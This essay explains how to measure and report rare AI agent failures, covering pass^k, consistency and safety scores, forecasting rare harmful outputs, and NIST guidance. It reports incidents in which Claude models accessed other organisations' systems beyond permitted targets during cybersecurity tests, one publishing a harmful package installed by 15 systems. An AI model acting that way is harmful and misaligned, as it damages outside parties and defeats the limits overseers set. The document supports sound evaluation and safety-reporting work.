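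If an agent succeeds on task t with probability qₜ, and attempts are independent, pass^k is the average of qₜ^k over all tasks. It can separate agents with the same average success rate, such as these two invented ones:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate by task | 90% on every task | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth |
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | almost 100% | 90% |
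| Eight successes in eight attempts | 43% | 90% |

Agent B is easier to work with because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. But pass^8 is a poor measure of very rare failures. An agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts on every task still has a pass^8 of 99.2 per cent, and the score doesn't reflect what happens when the agent fails.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency in a similar way for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded another 24 airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each model attempted each task five times. For a task with success rate q, the consistency score is (2q − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 0.64 and agent B would score 1. An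 agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the score is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team also reworded instructions, injected faults into the agents' tools, and compared the agents' stated confidence with their results. An overall score built from these measures rose only slightly over the two years, and barely at all on GAIA, although success rates rose a lot. The study covers two benchmarks with one agent setup for each, so results could differ for other kinds of work.

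### Counting severe failures separately

Rabanser and colleagues also score how much harm an agent does when it breaks a rule. A language model reads the record of each τ-bench run and looks for violations such as a wrong refund or a booking changed without permission. It rates each as low, medium or high, which count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is

1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity in those runs).

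They leave the safety score out of the overall score because safety violations are "inherently a *tail phenomenon*". Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 per cent. Averaging its safety with its other qualities would hide the danger, so they treat safety as a constraint that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores.

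The safety score is still an average. That agent would score 1 − (0.01 × 1) = 0.99, and so would an agent with a minor violation in 4 per cent of its runs, since 0.04 × 0.25 is also 0.01. Readers need the number of violations at each level to tell the two agents apart, and the team also published those counts. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation. Severe violations were rare, and the newest models had the fewest violations overall.

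Each model was run five times on each of 26 tasks, for a total of 130 runs. By the rule of three, a model with no severe violation in any of them could still commit one in up to 2.3 per cent of runs. If severe violations occur only on particular tasks, up to about 11 per cent of tasks could still produce them, because only 26 were tested.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test that records only success or failure learns nothing from a prompt that almost caused a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this missing information. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a prompt that it nearly always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. They call the chance of this the prompt's elicitation probability. From a small set of prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set:

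1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. They take the ten highest scores. For each one, they note the n for which one prompt in n scores at least that high.
3. They fit a straight line to these scores against log n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives a reason to expect such a line for many distributions.
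4. They extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use and convert the score back to a probability.

A straight line in these units means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

| One prompt in … | Elicitation probability at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
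| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |

None of the 1,000 tested prompts is likely to cause a failure in a single run, but the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to cause a failure about once in 60 attempts.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a target output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most of these tests, the target was one specific harmful sentence, because its probability is quick to compute. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude.

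Some forecasts were much less accurate than the average error suggests. Seventy-two per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the others were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86 per cent with a larger sample, when 900 prompts were used to forecast results for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

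In a more realistic test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that would make them useful to an attacker. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

A high total risk does not require any single dangerous prompt. If each prompt i has elicitation probability pᵢ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

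1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance, this comes to 63 per cent.

The forecasts rest on only ten values, so they can vary a lot from sample to sample. They also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which fails if attackers adapt or people find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues did not test a change in distribution. The line also cannot predict a sudden jump, such as the one that the fuzzer SlowFuzz found in bzip2 only after an hour of searching.

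Evaluators can instead search directly for prompts that cause a failure, as a fuzzer searches for slow inputs. Jones and colleagues point out that this search may find a failure so rare that it would never happen in practice, or may miss a common one by searching the wrong prompts.

### Test rates and accounts of incidents

AI developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, test results and risks. Most of the safety figures in it are rates from tests the developer set up. Developers also publish accounts of single incidents, which describe what a model did and what followed. The rates and the incident accounts can give very different impressions of the same model.

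In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

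The four incidents took place in seven runs, because one model attacked the same target in four of them. How rare this makes them depends on what one divides by:

| Basis | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 transcripts in the first search | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 481 million transcripts in the second search | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Simulated replication, Claude Mythos 5 | – | about 80% |
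| Simulated replication, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | – | about 30% |

The first search covered cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It missed a set of transcripts, including those of the fourth incident, which staff found in August. In the second search, Anthropic added logs from training and from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, most of which offered little opportunity for such an incident, and found no other cases as severe as these four. For the replication, Anthropic built a similar exercise that a model can solve only by going beyond the permitted targets, and measured how often each model took a severely harmful action.

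The replication shows how a model behaves once it is in this situation, and the searches give some idea of how often the situation came up. A reader who saw only the rate of one in 69 million might think that the models almost never act this way. In the replication, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the replication's rates to real systems.

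Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of them had combined signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet in an exercise with no permitted solution. The models could therefore do well on those tests for the same reason that a regex engine can look fast on a test suite that leaves out an input that slows it down, such as a row of a's and an X. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its pre-release tests and expects that other gaps remain.

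An incident account shows that a failure is possible and how far it can go, but not how often the model would repeat it. In one of the four incidents, a research model stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in that run, it continued the attack in most cases, so the stop may have been luck. Someone who read only the original transcript might have thought the model would reliably stop.

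The first explanation of why a model failed can also hold up less well than the description of what it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered the three incidents known at the time. The company then described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements.

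Incidents can affect a system card's overall judgment even if they hardly change a failure rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates alignment risk as low rather than very low because of the incidents the company had disclosed.

### What the guidance asks for

Official guidance on reporting AI test results is new and voluntary. The US standards agency NIST released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the NIST page announcing the draft, lists three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, but NIST also asked for comments from people who use the results, such as buyers of AI systems.

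*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton researchers, draws on the study by Rabanser and colleagues. According to the comment, the draft lists worst-case measurement and the release of transcripts as emerging practices, and says that an assessment of serious risks may look at a model's best or worst behaviour instead of its average. The draft also recommends that evaluators consider reporting the result for each test item alongside the totals. Readers could then see whether a pooled failure rate of 1 per cent includes a task that always fails.

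The Princeton group wants the final version to go further. The group recommends that evaluators run each task several times and report the variation between runs, the worst outcomes and the distribution of failures by severity. It also asks benchmark designers to state which rules an agent must not break, so that evaluators can count violations of each. In the group's view, claims about a model should depend on how the model will be used. For example, an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time may be good enough only if a person checks its work.

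A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, uses data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show that generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models, can often estimate the uncertainty of a score more precisely. This helps a reader judge whether two averages differ, but a precise average can still hide a severe failure.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include nine countries and the European Union, develops shared methods for evaluating advanced AI. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results, all of which matter for rare failures. One of its recommendations is still relevant to such failures. Evaluators who keep adjusting a test to get the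 most out of a model should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This record helps readers judge how hard the evaluators searched. The network also advises evaluators to check automatic grading against human judgment on a representative sample.

The most specific guidance on incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits set for it. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident. The agencies recommend that organisations set criteria and severity scores for both in advance, keep evidence,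 notify the government and share information publicly. They list severity scores among the areas that need future work, so two organisations may currently grade the same event differently.

Near-misses are useful for the same reason as small elicitation probabilities. They happen more often than the failures themselves, so an organisation can learn from them before anything serious occurs. The Princeton comment cites aviation, where an anonymous reporting system has greatly improved safety.

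### Objections to reporting the worst result

The worst result in a small sample depends heavily on luck. Suppose an agent fails severely once in 1,000 runs on average, and two evaluators test it 500 times each. Each has a 39 per cent chance of seeing a severe failure. There is a 48 per cent chance that only one of them sees one, in which case they would publish opposite findings about the same agent. This is a good reason to report the worst result alongside the average, as the Princeton group asks. Jones and colleagues reduce the noise by using the ten highest values instead of one. They also forecast how often a dangerous prompt would occur, and averaging these forecasts over many samples cut the error by about half, though this requires many more test prompts.

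The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly a developer searches. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it kept searching, and a developer that never searched would have had none to report. Ranking companies by their number of known incidents would therefore favor those that search least. Publishing the size of the search, as Anthropic did, lets readers distinguish a developer that searched and found nothing from one that didn't search. Two searches may still not be comparable, because their methods and the transcripts available may differ.

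It is easier to compare models with equal effort in a benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues gave every model the same tasks and the same number of runs. They also suggest that organisations set minimum levels for consistency and safety before letting an agent work on real systems. With a minimum level, organisations don't need to rank models by their worst result, but someone still has to decide how many runs are enough to show that a model meets it.

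Severity scores involve judgment, and changing the weights can change which agent looks safer. In the earlier example, an agent with a catastrophic failure in 1 per cent of runs and one with a minor violation in 4 per cent both scored 0.99. If a minor violation counted as 0.1 instead of 0.25, the second agent would score 0.996 and appear safer. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such choices are subjective and that the language model that judges violations can be wrong. They publish the number of violations at each severity level, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.
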